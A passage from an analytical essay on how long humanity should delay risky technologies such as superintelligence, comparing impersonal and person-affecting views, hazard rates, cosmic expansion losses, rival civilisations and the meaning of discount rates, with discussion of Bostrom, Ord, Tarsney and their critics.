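In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the danger from asteroids, comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it builds up over time. A step risk comes from making a particular transition, and it doesn't depend in any simple way on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where going twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. In the formula, h is a state risk and p₀ is a step risk.

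The risk from the delayed technology (p₀) and the annual risk from other sources (h) are easy to confuse because the same estimate often includes both. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe in the coming century at one in six, or 0.18 per cent a year. If all of that counted in h, the best wait in the example would be 21 years. But Ord's figure includes dangers from technologies that people haven't developed yet, and the largest is artificial intelligence, with a risk of about one in ten. If AI is the technology that people are delaying, its risk belongs in p₀, and including it in h would count it twice. Removing it from h leaves a little under 0.08 per cent a year and raises the best wait to about 38 years.

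A broader pause would lower h further, since it would postpone other step risks too. A narrow pause lets other technologies keep advancing, so h may rise. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, predicts that further breakthroughs will make more devastating weapons possible and easier to use effectively.

The technology may also end some state risks. For example, a civilisation spread over many star systems could survive an asteroid impact on any one planet. The formula already includes this reason to hurry, because the factor e^(−hT) accounts for the chance of dying out before the protection arrives. If the hazard continues unchanged afterwards, a year's delay still reduces the expected value by a fraction h, since the settlers start a year later and can expect no more time after that than if they had started earlier.

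Someone who cares only about people now alive would also have to count how many of them die of old age during the wait, as Bostrom has done for the timing of superintelligence.

### Natural and man-made hazards

The best evidence about h concerns natural disasters. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues all but rule out a natural extinction risk as high as one in 14,000 a year, because a species facing that risk would have only about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, as *Homo sapiens* has. At their upper limit of one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so a risk that high is unlikely but possible. The same reasoning applied to the genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, puts the risk below one in 870,000 a year.

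In the example, those three rates give best waits of 85, 121 and 168 years. The rates are upper limits, so if nature were the only danger, people should probably wait longer.

The selection effect that weakens Christiano's argument from the age of the universe could also weaken this one, since only a surviving species can study its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become capable of science. If extinction were common, most species that reached that stage would have done so unusually quickly and would have a short history, but humans have a long one. In the simplest version of the model, correcting for the selection effect weakens the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. The record would be useless only if becoming capable of science always took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they find implausible.

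They offer no such guarantee for dangers that earlier humans never faced, such as nuclear war. Estimates of man-made risk are judgements, and they vary enough to change the decision. Tarsney (2020) collects several in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He reads the most pessimistic, from the astronomer Martin Rees, as giving humanity an even chance of surviving the century. That implies an extinction risk of about 0.69 per cent a year, which is too high to justify any wait in the example. In an informal survey at a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks, the median estimate of 19 participants was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. That is roughly 0.23 per cent a year, which allows a wait of 16 years. Tarsney reports that the more optimistic estimates still generally imply a risk of at least one in 10,000 a year, which allows a wait of at most 78 years. Stern's allowance for extinction,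 one in a thousand a year, allows the 33 years shown in the table.

If the man-made part of h is anywhere in this range, it is at least half a million times λ.

### Rival civilisations

We might lose galaxies to other civilisations that settle them first, as well as to cosmic expansion. The physicist S. Jay Olson has modelled this in a series of papers. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) treats civilisations like bubbles in boiling water. In the model, civilisations appear at random places, expand in every direction at a constant speed, and keep whatever they reach first.

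A rough yearly loss follows from these assumptions. Suppose rivals surround us at a distance of D light years, and that everyone sets out today and travels at a fraction f of the speed of light. The border will form halfway, at D/2. If we set out a year late, it will form f/2 light years closer to us. Because volume goes with the cube of the radius, the fraction of our territory lost is

3 × (f/2)/(D/2) = 3f/D

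If D is one billion light years and speeds are close to that of light, the loss is about three parts in a billion, or 17 times λ. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the two sides would meet after t = D/(2f) years, so the loss equals 3/(2t). We can therefore estimate it from t alone, even if the rivals started before us.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) estimate that time at roughly 200 million to 2 billion years in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They assume that evolution must complete a number of "hard steps" before advanced life can appear, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet lasts. The chance of completing n steps rises as the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Many small stars will burn far longer than the Sun, so by this reasoning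 more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

Humans therefore seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues explain this by arguing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, and that new ones must evolve before then because they can't evolve in occupied territory. They calculate that expanding civilisations now hold 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. On this account, astronomers don't see these civilisations because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they would already have occupied most of the places from which they could be seen.

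A meeting in 200 million to 2 billion years implies a yearly loss of 0.75 to 7.5 parts in a billion, or about 4 to 42 times λ. Even the highest rate shortens the best wait in the example only from 343 years to 268. It is also far from certain that these rivals exist. The argument for them depends on the assumptions that humanity appeared at a typical date for an expanding civilisation to begin, and that life can develop around small, long-lived stars much as it did here. If those stars are barren, humans aren't early, and rivals aren't needed to explain when we appeared.

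Olson's own calculations lead to a similar loss. In his default scenario, a very early civilisation ends up with several hundred times as much territory as one that starts today. The earliest he considers possible would have started about six billion years ago, so the average loss is about one part in a billion a year. He chose the scenario for its convenient timescales and doesn't claim that it is the most probable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) simplifies the model to civilisations that appear at random and expand spherically among separate galaxies. The simpler model is easier to use but no better supported, because both versions depend on how often expanding civilisations appear, which nobody has measured.

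The loss would reach one part in a million a year only if rivals travelling near the speed of light were about three million light years away, barely further than the Andromeda galaxy. This looks very unlikely. Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, examined 81 scenarios, using the untouched state of the Milky Way to limit how common such civilisations can be. In nearly all the plausible scenarios, the nearest civilisation visible from Earth is at a cosmological distance.

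A civilisation that delays expanding could lose most of its potential territory if it then sees another civilisation already doing so. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates where the border would fall between a civilisation that sets out now and one that it can already see in the early stages of expanding. Suppose the other started three billion light years away, and both travel at 90 per cent of the speed of light. By the time light from the start of its expansion reaches the latecomer, its frontier has covered nine tenths of the distance and is about 340 million years from arriving. By Olson's formula, the latecomer would get around 6 per cent of the territory it could have settled alone. At 60 per cent of the speed of light it would get 27 per cent, and more territory in absolute terms, because the other civilisation would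 have had a smaller head start. In the faster case, each further year of delay would lose the latecomer about three parts in a billion of its remaining share.

### Events that cancel our influence

Whether a rival's gain is a loss depends on what people value. Tarsney's model treats the arrival of another civilisation differently from Olson's. Tarsney asks whether anything done today can predictably affect the far future, and compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is cash transfers to very poor people, worth about 3,000 years of healthy life. The other is research on pandemics, which he assumes raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately pessimistic figure. In his model, if humanity survives, settlers spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people.

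The benefit of the research lasts until what Tarsney calls an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether humanity survived those first thousand years. The event may be negative, such as a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway. It may also be positive, if humanity has died out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere to take its place. If these events happen at a constant rate of n a year, the chance that the research still makes a difference after t years is e^(−nt), and its expected value is

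p × ∫ v(t) e^(−nt) dt

where p is the gain in the chance of survival and v(t) is the value that a surviving civilisation achieves in year t. The nullifying events therefore work exactly like a discount rate.

Since the volume settled grows with the cube of time, much of the total value depends on 1/n⁴, where n is the annual rate of nullifying events. Over a good part of the range, the research becomes 10,000 times as valuable if these events are ten times rarer. It is worth more than the cash transfers if n is below about 0.000182, or one in 5,500 a year. In the version published in 2023, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the research is compared with vitamin supplements worth 10,000 years of healthy life, and the threshold is about 0.000135.

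Tarsney also models a 500-year delay in settlement, which lowers the first threshold only to 0.000178. The effect looks small because a slight fall in n makes up for a long delay. At a rate of 0.000182, the delay removes about 9 per cent of the value of settlement. Cosmic expansion would remove nine parts in 100 million over the same period, a millionth as much. Tarsney leaves expansion out of the model, reasoning that it becomes important only after billions of years.

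In Olson's model, a galaxy that goes to another civilisation is lost, whereas in Tarsney's, another civilisation can restore the value that human extinction destroyed. Someone who values any flourishing civilisation in a galaxy equally should leave rivals out of r, and should also regard human extinction as somewhat less bad, because a replacement may arise. But Tarsney doubts that replacements arise more often than once in a million years, so the gap could be long. Someone who expects aliens to do nothing worthwhile with their galaxies should count all of those galaxies as lost.

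### The long reflection

Some philosophers want a much longer pause than the example allows, and for a different reason. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. He calls the middle stage the long reflection. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has also argued for it, has suggested it might last tens of thousands of years.

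The case for reflecting before settling space is that settlement may be irreversible. Nobody could call back settlers who had left for distant galaxies at nearly the speed of light, and they might spread mistaken values through billions of star systems.

Ten thousand years of reflection would forfeit 1.8 parts in a million of the reachable galaxies, so if expansion were the only concern, the delay would be worthwhile if it made the future better by one part in 550,000. Bostrom's exchange accepted a delay a thousand times as long to reduce risk by one percentage point. The risk of extinction during the wait again matters far more than the lost galaxies. The record of *Homo sapiens* puts the upper limit on natural extinction risk at one in 87,000 a year, which gives an 11 per cent chance of extinction over ten thousand years. At one in a thousand a year, the chance of surviving that long is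 about one in 22,000.

Ord's proposal therefore depends on his order of events. To lose no more than 1 per cent of the future over ten thousand years of reflection, people would have to keep the total hazard below about one in a million a year. That is slightly stricter than the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derive for natural risk alone from the record of *Homo*. People would therefore need to deal with nearly all man-made risk, and perhaps some natural risk, before they began to reflect.

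A civilisation could avoid even the small loss to cosmic expansion by sending out machines to claim galaxies and hold them until the reflection was over. But somebody would have to decide in advance whom the machines should obey, and that decision might settle much of what the reflection was supposed to leave open.

### When a pause backfires

The formula assumes that the risk falls while people wait, which may not happen. Engineers often learn how a machine fails by building and running it, so a pause that prevents this may also stop most of the learning. If k is zero, there is no reason to wait, however low r is.

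A pause might also remove only part of the danger. Suppose that 9 of the original 10 percentage points of risk are unavoidable and the remaining one falls at 5 per cent a year. With r equal to λ, waiting about 300 years would still be right, though it would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. With r equal to one in a thousand, waiting even a year would do more harm than good.

A pause could make matters worse if only careful groups observe it. Their competitors here are other people rather than aliens, and can take far more than a few parts in a billion. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups of the same species racing to settle the universe and concludes that if each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. A group that waits alone while its competitor builds up resources may therefore lose everything it hoped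 to settle. If the competitor is also more reckless, the wait raises the chance of catastrophe. Careful groups have a good reason to wait only if they can get the others to wait too, or if they are far enough ahead to finish first despite the delay.

Enforcing a worldwide pause for centuries would create its own danger, because some authority would have to watch for violations everywhere and be strong enough to stop them. Robin Hanson, the economist who led the work on expanding aliens, has objected to the long reflection because a government powerful enough to impose it might never allow it to end. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill acknowledges a version of this problem, which he calls the "lock-in paradox", where people may have to make some institutions permanent to keep the future open.

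In the example, with r at one in a thousand, the best wait raises the expected value from 90 to 94.9 per cent. It would therefore be better not to wait if setting up the authority carried more than about a 5 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. If that chance built up over time instead, it would belong in h, and half a per cent a year would by itself bring h close to 0.56 per cent, the level at which waiting is no longer worthwhile.

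Shorter pauses need less power to enforce, and most of the benefit comes early. In the example, 92 per cent of the original risk is gone after the first 50 years. Under the formula, with r equal to λ, the pause should last another 293 years to remove the rest, but those years add less than one percentage point to the chance of success. Even a 1 per cent chance that the authority would become permanent in that time would be enough reason to stop at 50.

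## Delaying superintelligence when present lives count

Bostrom's willingness to accept ten million years of delay to reduce risk by one percentage point became a practical question once people began to argue about pausing artificial intelligence. Eevee (2024), in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum for objections to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the building of the most powerful AI systems. Matthew Barnett replied that useful technology should normally come sooner. A cure for cancer that arrives in 5 years instead of 15 saves people who would have died in between, and he expects most effects of AI to be good in the same way.

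Barnett would refuse a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points, but might support one that lowered it by 10 percentage points. On the impersonal view, he should accept both if λ is the only drawback of delay. A five-year delay loses about nine ten-billionths of the reachable galaxies, and even the smaller reduction in risk is worth about 11,000 times as much.

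After another participant quoted Bostrom's exchange, Barnett asked how many people took it literally and would accept a ten-million-year pause, if possible, to reduce existential risk by a single percentage point. He suspected, from the votes against his other comments, that a fair number might. He proposed a "pragmatic" discount rate above zero, even for people who care equally about every generation, because forecasts become less reliable further into the future. Even at a rate of two parts in a million a year, the five-year delay is as bad as adding 0.001 percentage points of risk.

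Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that any fixed discount rate leads to absurd conclusions over long enough periods. At 0.47 per cent a year, a figure he took from a report on the risks of biotechnology, a civilisation 10,000 years away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth of one today. By that reasoning, people living 10,000 years ago should have accepted a slightly better meal in return for present civilisation never existing. David Manheim calls this "candy bar extinction", because at any fixed rate a chocolate bar now is worth more than preventing humanity's certain extinction if that extinction is far enough in the future.

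Barnett conceded there was a decent case against fixed rates. He suggested tying the rate to how much the world is likely to change at each date, so it would rise until advanced AI arrives and fall as technology matures. Habryka thought this roughly right for anyone who wants to use a discount rate at all. They still differed about the very long run. If some set of values or institutions eventually becomes permanent, the distant future might be easy to predict and need no further discount, but Barnett doubted that any would become permanent.

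Poor forecasts are a weak reason to discount extinction, because we can easily predict that an extinct species will have no civilisation in a million years, even though nobody can predict what a surviving one would be like. Two other participants, Søren Elverlin and Greg Colbourn, disagreed with Barnett because they think a five-year pause would lower the risk by about 10 percentage points or more. A 10-point reduction would make the pause worthwhile at any discount rate below about 2 per cent, so their disagreement with Barnett is mostly about AI rather than the discount rate.

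Some people also use the loss of galaxies as an argument against a pause. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore reports hearing that every day of waiting puts more galaxies out of reach forever. At Ord's rate of three galaxies a year, a day's delay loses about one part in two trillion of the reachable total. That loss is far too small to decide whether to pause. If the decision depends on how things go for people alive now, the deaths of people waiting for better medicine matter much more.

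### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses the person-affecting view to work out how long to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He leaves the impersonal analysis for possible later work. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will die within decades if nothing changes, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Some critics instead compare it to playing Russian roulette with the whole species.

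He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

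(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the technology left ageing untouched and added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and let m₁ be the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. As in the earlier delay formula, the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate of k a year. With a launch after T years, the average person can expect to live another

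(1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × [1 − p₀e^(−kT)]/m₁

years. The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while waiting. The rest counts the years after the launch, multiplied by the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch itself. The total is greatest when

T = (1/k) ln[p₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Individual deaths now play the part that λ + h played on the impersonal view.

If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8.1 months, by which time the risk is still nearly 19 per cent. The table covers this case, and another in which the risk starts higher and falls more slowly, under the successive models in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

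| Assumption added | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 14.3 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 75.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | launch at once | 27.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 31.7 years |

(One entry elsewhere in the paper looks like a slip. For a 95 per cent risk falling by 1 per cent a year, it gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

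Discounting lengthens the optimal delay when present lives count, whereas on the impersonal view it increased the loss from delay. A failed launch takes away the next few decades of people's lives, while a successful one adds centuries, mostly in the distant future. Discounting shrinks that distant gain much more than the near loss, so people should accept less risk to get it. If life after the launch would be far better as well as longer, the effect can reverse, because impatient people dislike waiting for the improvement.

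Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and the last row accounts for this. Bostrom raises discounted quality-adjusted life years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so twice as many years are worth only about 1.7 times as much. This makes people more cautious, but not by much.

Very long waits are best only when the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting brings little benefit.

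### The price of a year on each view

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, or 62 million a year. That is 0.75 per cent of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people. If a successful launch would have saved them, this is the loss from a year's delay on the person-affecting view, and it is about 42 million times λ. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would then justify about 16 months of delay, compared with 56 million years at Ord's rate. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, asked in September 2026 for an extra year or two. That delay would put at most four parts in ten billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach, but between 62 and 124 million people would die in the meantime. To be justified on the person-affecting view, it would have to lower the risk by about 0.75 to 1.5 percentage points.

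The same safety work can therefore justify very different delays. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 8 months, while the impersonal formula gives 176 years if λ is the only loss from waiting. With an 80 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the waits are 14 years and about 1,750 years. If humanity also faces a one in a thousand chance each year of extinction from other causes, the impersonal waits fall to 29 and 217 years.

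Bostrom's formula also makes the best wait too short. His death rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but it is more than three times the current rate, because the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. Using 0.75 per cent instead raises the best wait in the 20 per cent case from 8 months to about 11 years. That is too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The right answer is probably several years.

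Bostrom assumes people will live 1,400 years. Some readers thought this arbitrary and suggested a million. That would shorten the best wait before launching superintelligence only from 8 months to 5, because nearly all of the value already lies after the launch. If the technology added only 20 years of life, the best wait would be nearly 11 years.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after the launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting another year, and the wait makes the launch safer. For someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year, an immediate launch is best if the risk from launching is below about 32 per cent and falling by a tenth a year. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or very poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose.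 Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually bring the best date forward.

Groups that value the future differently may also respond differently to the same safety research. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks. Better safety techniques might then lead selfish people to launch AGI sooner, at a risk that humanity as a whole should refuse, so spreading these techniques would not always lower existential risk.

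### Hurrying first and pausing later

In the simple model, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers had built a system capable enough to launch. Until then, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once they had the finished system, they could test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years of slower progress, and little after that.

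A pause is most useful during the rapid stage. For many combinations of starting risk and rate of progress, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In several scenarios, developing the system faster than planned is also best, because the rapid safety work starts earlier and fewer people die before the launch. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause need not have a fixed length. In one version of the model, developers don't know the initial risk, and they test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth. A system with a 60 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 60 per cent of the time. The tests can identify a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. Developers who launch sooner after passes and later after failures do better on average than those who set a date in advance,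 provided they actually wait when the tests go badly.

Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, because that pause ends by itself when somebody catches up. He worries more about government bans. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so that AI advances explosively when the ban ends. An exemption for national security might also move the work into military hands.

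If safety work is fastest near the end, pausing then makes sense on either view of whose lives count. The case for hurrying beforehand depends much more on counting present deaths, because on the impersonal view the stage of rapid safety work would be just as useful if it began a century later, unless the risk of extinction from other causes were high.

### The critics

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and that he is only working out what the person-affecting view implies. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if the half they postpone might come too late. He fears that policymakers and AI executives, including Amodei, will take Bostrom's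 conclusions literally. Häggström's accusation seems partly fair, since Bostrom ends with practical advice, and its call for haste depends on the person-affecting view.

Häggström also objects that the model counts how well people's lives go but leaves out most of what they want. He expects that an ordinary person would find it crazy to be asked what chance of everyone being killed they would accept for a life of a thousand years. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their families, but he thinks its effects roughly cancel, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. His argument covers only people who are already alive, and Häggström cares about later generations too. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

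Commenters on LessWrong made similar objections. One compared the model to a planner who decides when a patient should have surgery without asking the patient. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may form part of a more complex and plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing.

Another critic argued that existing people care whether humanity has a future, and that governments plan for it, for example when they bury nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations, and that his earlier papers on the impersonal view were even further from how societies make decisions. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. That seems right, and it is a serious problem if the model is used to guide policy,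 because the model treats extinction as no worse than the deaths it causes.

In a note, Bostrom allows the risk of catastrophe to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter pointed out that the simplest version of the model would then justify killing up to 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom said that he hadn't meant to show that such a risk was acceptable, and that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The commenter replied that the fuller model has the same problem. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent. Killing 32 per cent of humanity for certain would be horrifying but, unlike a failed gamble, it would leave survivors to continue the species.

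The same commenter asked whether people who repeated the calculation every year, always with 40 years of life ahead of them, would postpone the launch by three years each time and so never launch. Under Bostrom's formula they would not, because each year of safety work lowers the starting risk and shortens the remaining wait by exactly a year. Bostrom acknowledges that real people might still keep putting it off.

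Several readers thought Bostrom had neglected other ways to keep people alive, such as medicine against ageing or preserving brains for later revival. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but he expects few people to choose preservation and notes that longevity research has been slow. Faster research could have a large effect. In one example from the paper, a treatment that cuts age-related decline by 90 per cent arrives within five years, and a 50-year wait then leads to fewer deaths than a 10-year wait does now. Bostrom gives no probability for such a breakthrough, so his main results make almost no allowance for it.

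Others objected that death isn't the worst outcome, since whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to enslave everyone else permanently. The formula treats a failed launch as the end of life, with a value of zero. If some failures would be worse than that, people should wait longer.

The results also change a lot if people care even moderately about what comes after them. One commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice would extend the wait from 8 months to nearly 11 years and reduce the risk at launch from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent.

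## Whether the loss of resources is a discount rate

With the same safety research, the best wait before launching superintelligence was 176 years when λ was the only loss counted and 8 months when the deaths of people now alive were counted. Both answers come from similar formulas with different rates, but the rates aren't interchangeable because they depend on different things. Anyone who uses λ as a rate of time preference will get some decisions badly wrong.

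### What each rate depends on

If two equally happy people live a billion years apart in a galaxy that settlers reached long ago, a ρ of 1 per cent makes the later life count for practically nothing beside the earlier one. λ gives no reason to weigh the two lives differently, because the settlers are already there and can use the galaxy however far it drifts from Earth.

The hazard rate, h, makes the later life less likely, because the galaxy's civilisation might collapse first, but it doesn't make that life less valuable if it happens.

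| Rate | What it depends on | Effect on the later life |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (ρ) | When the benefit occurs | Counts for less |
| Hazard rate (h) | Whether civilisation survives | Less likely to happen |
| Cosmic loss rate (λ) | When settlers depart | None |
| Death rate of people now alive | Which people benefit | None |

Someone who mistook λ for ρ would count the later life as worth 84 per cent of the earlier one. If the lives were a trillion years apart, which is possible because the smallest stars burn for that long, the later one would count for about 10⁻⁷⁸ as much. The mistake is harmless over a few thousand years, but it would leave out almost all the value of the later history of every settled galaxy.

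### A melting store of ice

Suppose a village stores 100 tonnes of ice, and a tenth of it melts each year. If the villagers leave it all until next year, they will have 90 tonnes, so the return on waiting is −10 per cent. This gives them a reason to use the ice now even if they care equally about both years. An economist would call the melting depreciation, and λ is also a depreciation rate, since it measures how fast the stock of reachable galaxies shrinks while nobody sets out for them.

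The economist Irving Fisher, in *The theory of interest*, treated impatience and the opportunities people have as separate determinants of interest. He imagined sailors shipwrecked on a barren island with a fixed supply of hard-tack, a ship's biscuit that keeps. The sailors have the same human nature as anyone else, but a pound of hard-tack saved today is still a pound when they eat it later, so the return on waiting is zero. Fisher also pointed out that a loan of strawberries made in summer and repaid in winter could carry negative interest.

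Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, explains how such returns relate to the Ramsey formula. The sum ρ + ηg is a hurdle, meaning the return that an investment has to exceed before it makes the overall outcome better. What the investment actually yields is a separate quantity, r. If a society has already chosen the best possible path, the two are equal:

r = ρ + ηg

Kelleher calls this the Ramsey rule, to distinguish it from the formula for the hurdle alone. Melting lowers r but does not affect ρ.

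If the villagers are patient and expect to be no richer or poorer next year, their hurdle is zero. Waiting returns −10 per cent, so they should use the ice now. But if they expect to have a fifth less to consume next year, and η is 1, a tonne of ice will do 1.25 times as much good then as it does today. The 0.9 tonnes left from each tonne they store will do as much good as 1.125 tonnes today, so they should store some ice even though it melts.

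The same reasoning applies to a civilisation deciding when to leave for other galaxies. Its return on waiting is −λ plus whatever it gains in the meantime, such as faster spacecraft or a better chance of survival. If its hurdle rate is zero, it should wait whenever those gains exceed λ. A planner who also set ρ equal to λ would count the loss twice and require gains of 2λ before waiting.

### The case for the name

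A strict definition of discounting excludes λ because λ isn't a preference. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* describes discounted utility theory as a way of adding time preferences, which are preferences about when outcomes occur, to the standard theory of choice under uncertainty.

But a definition that strict would exclude much of what economists usually put into a discount rate. Readers of Dickens's *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* discussed whether changes in the opportunities to do good belong in one. The argument for leaving them out is that they change how much welfare money can produce, not how much that welfare is worth. One commenter replied that this seems true of every factor on Dickens's list except pure time preference. The commenter is right, and the same argument would also exclude Stern's allowance for extinction.

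*Chasing Infinities* gives the word two separate uses, for the strength of a time preference and for opportunity cost. Someone who refuses to give up $100 today for $101 next year might be impatient, or might simply have a bank that pays 2 per cent. λ fits the second use. If V is the value of setting out now, the option to set out in t years is worth

V × e^(−λt)

An option to leave in a million years is therefore worth 99.982 per cent as much as an option to leave today. A civilisation that cared only about the total should be indifferent between leaving for certain in a million years and leaving today with about a 1 in 5,600 chance of failure. A discount factor affects decisions in the same way, which is an argument for calling λ a discount rate.

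Economists also use interest rates as discount rates without ranking one generation's welfare above another's. In Kelleher's example, an economist setting a pollution tax may need to add up what people in different centuries would pay for cleaner air. Because a dollar today can grow into several dollars later, the economist uses interest rates to convert the later payments into today's money. Kelleher argues that philosophers who condemn this practice have overlooked that it belongs to a framework for finding trades that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

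This method gives a negative rate for a shrinking resource, though. A villager who promises to deliver a tonne of ice next year has to set aside 1.11 tonnes now, so delivering a tonne next year requires more ice than delivering one today. By contrast, a claim on whatever remains of a stored tonne next year delivers only 0.9 tonnes, so a patient villager values it a tenth less than a tonne today. λ is a discount of this kind, on a claim to whatever galaxies are still within reach at a later date. Applying it to a fixed benefit that is certain to arrive would be a mistake.

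### What counts as a resource

The main attraction of λ is that it seems objective. Economists choose ρ partly based on their moral views, whereas anyone who rejects Ord's estimate has to dispute the cosmology. But Ord estimates how fast galaxies go out of reach, and converting that into a rate at which value disappears requires judgements that astronomical observations can't settle.

The value of λ depends partly on what one counts. For a civilisation that could use only starlight, the unused light adds about a fifth or somewhat more to λ, while the amount of matter in galaxies it has already secured hardly shrinks. For someone who values only a civilisation whose members can stay in contact, the yearly loss from expansion is almost zero, because the Local Group will stay together.

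The loss from delay also depends on whose use of a galaxy counts. A galaxy that leaves our affectable universe still exists, and a civilisation closer to it may settle it. Suppose other civilisations would eventually fill four fifths of the galaxies we could have reached, regardless of where those galaxies are, and that their lives are worth as much as ours. A year's delay then loses only λ/5 of the total value. But human extinction would also lose only a fifth of the total, so the length of delay that offsets a given reduction in extinction risk is unchanged.

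### How value grows with resources

Ord treats twice as many galaxies as twice as good, other things being equal. Suppose instead that value is proportional to resources raised to a power, α. After a delay of t years, the resources have shrunk to e^(−λt) of what they were, and their value has shrunk to

(e^(−λt))^α = e^(−αλt)

The yearly loss of value is therefore αλ. If α is 0.5, a civilisation needs four times as many galaxies to produce twice as much value, and a year's delay loses a fraction λ/2 of the value. If α is 2, doubling the galaxies quadruples the value. That might be true if value came from connections between pairs of settlements, but expansion will eventually cut most of those connections.

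Value may also approach an upper limit as the number of galaxies grows. The last row of the table covers the case where N galaxies produce N/(N + 1) of the greatest possible value, so a single galaxy produces half of it.

| How value grows | Yearly loss of value | Delay that offsets one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 28 million years |
| α = 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56 million years |
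| α = 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 110 million years |
| α = 0.1 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 560 million years |
| Bounded, half the limit reached with one galaxy | 9 × 10⁻²¹ | about 110 billion years |

In the bounded case, the delay could continue until only 99 galaxies remained.

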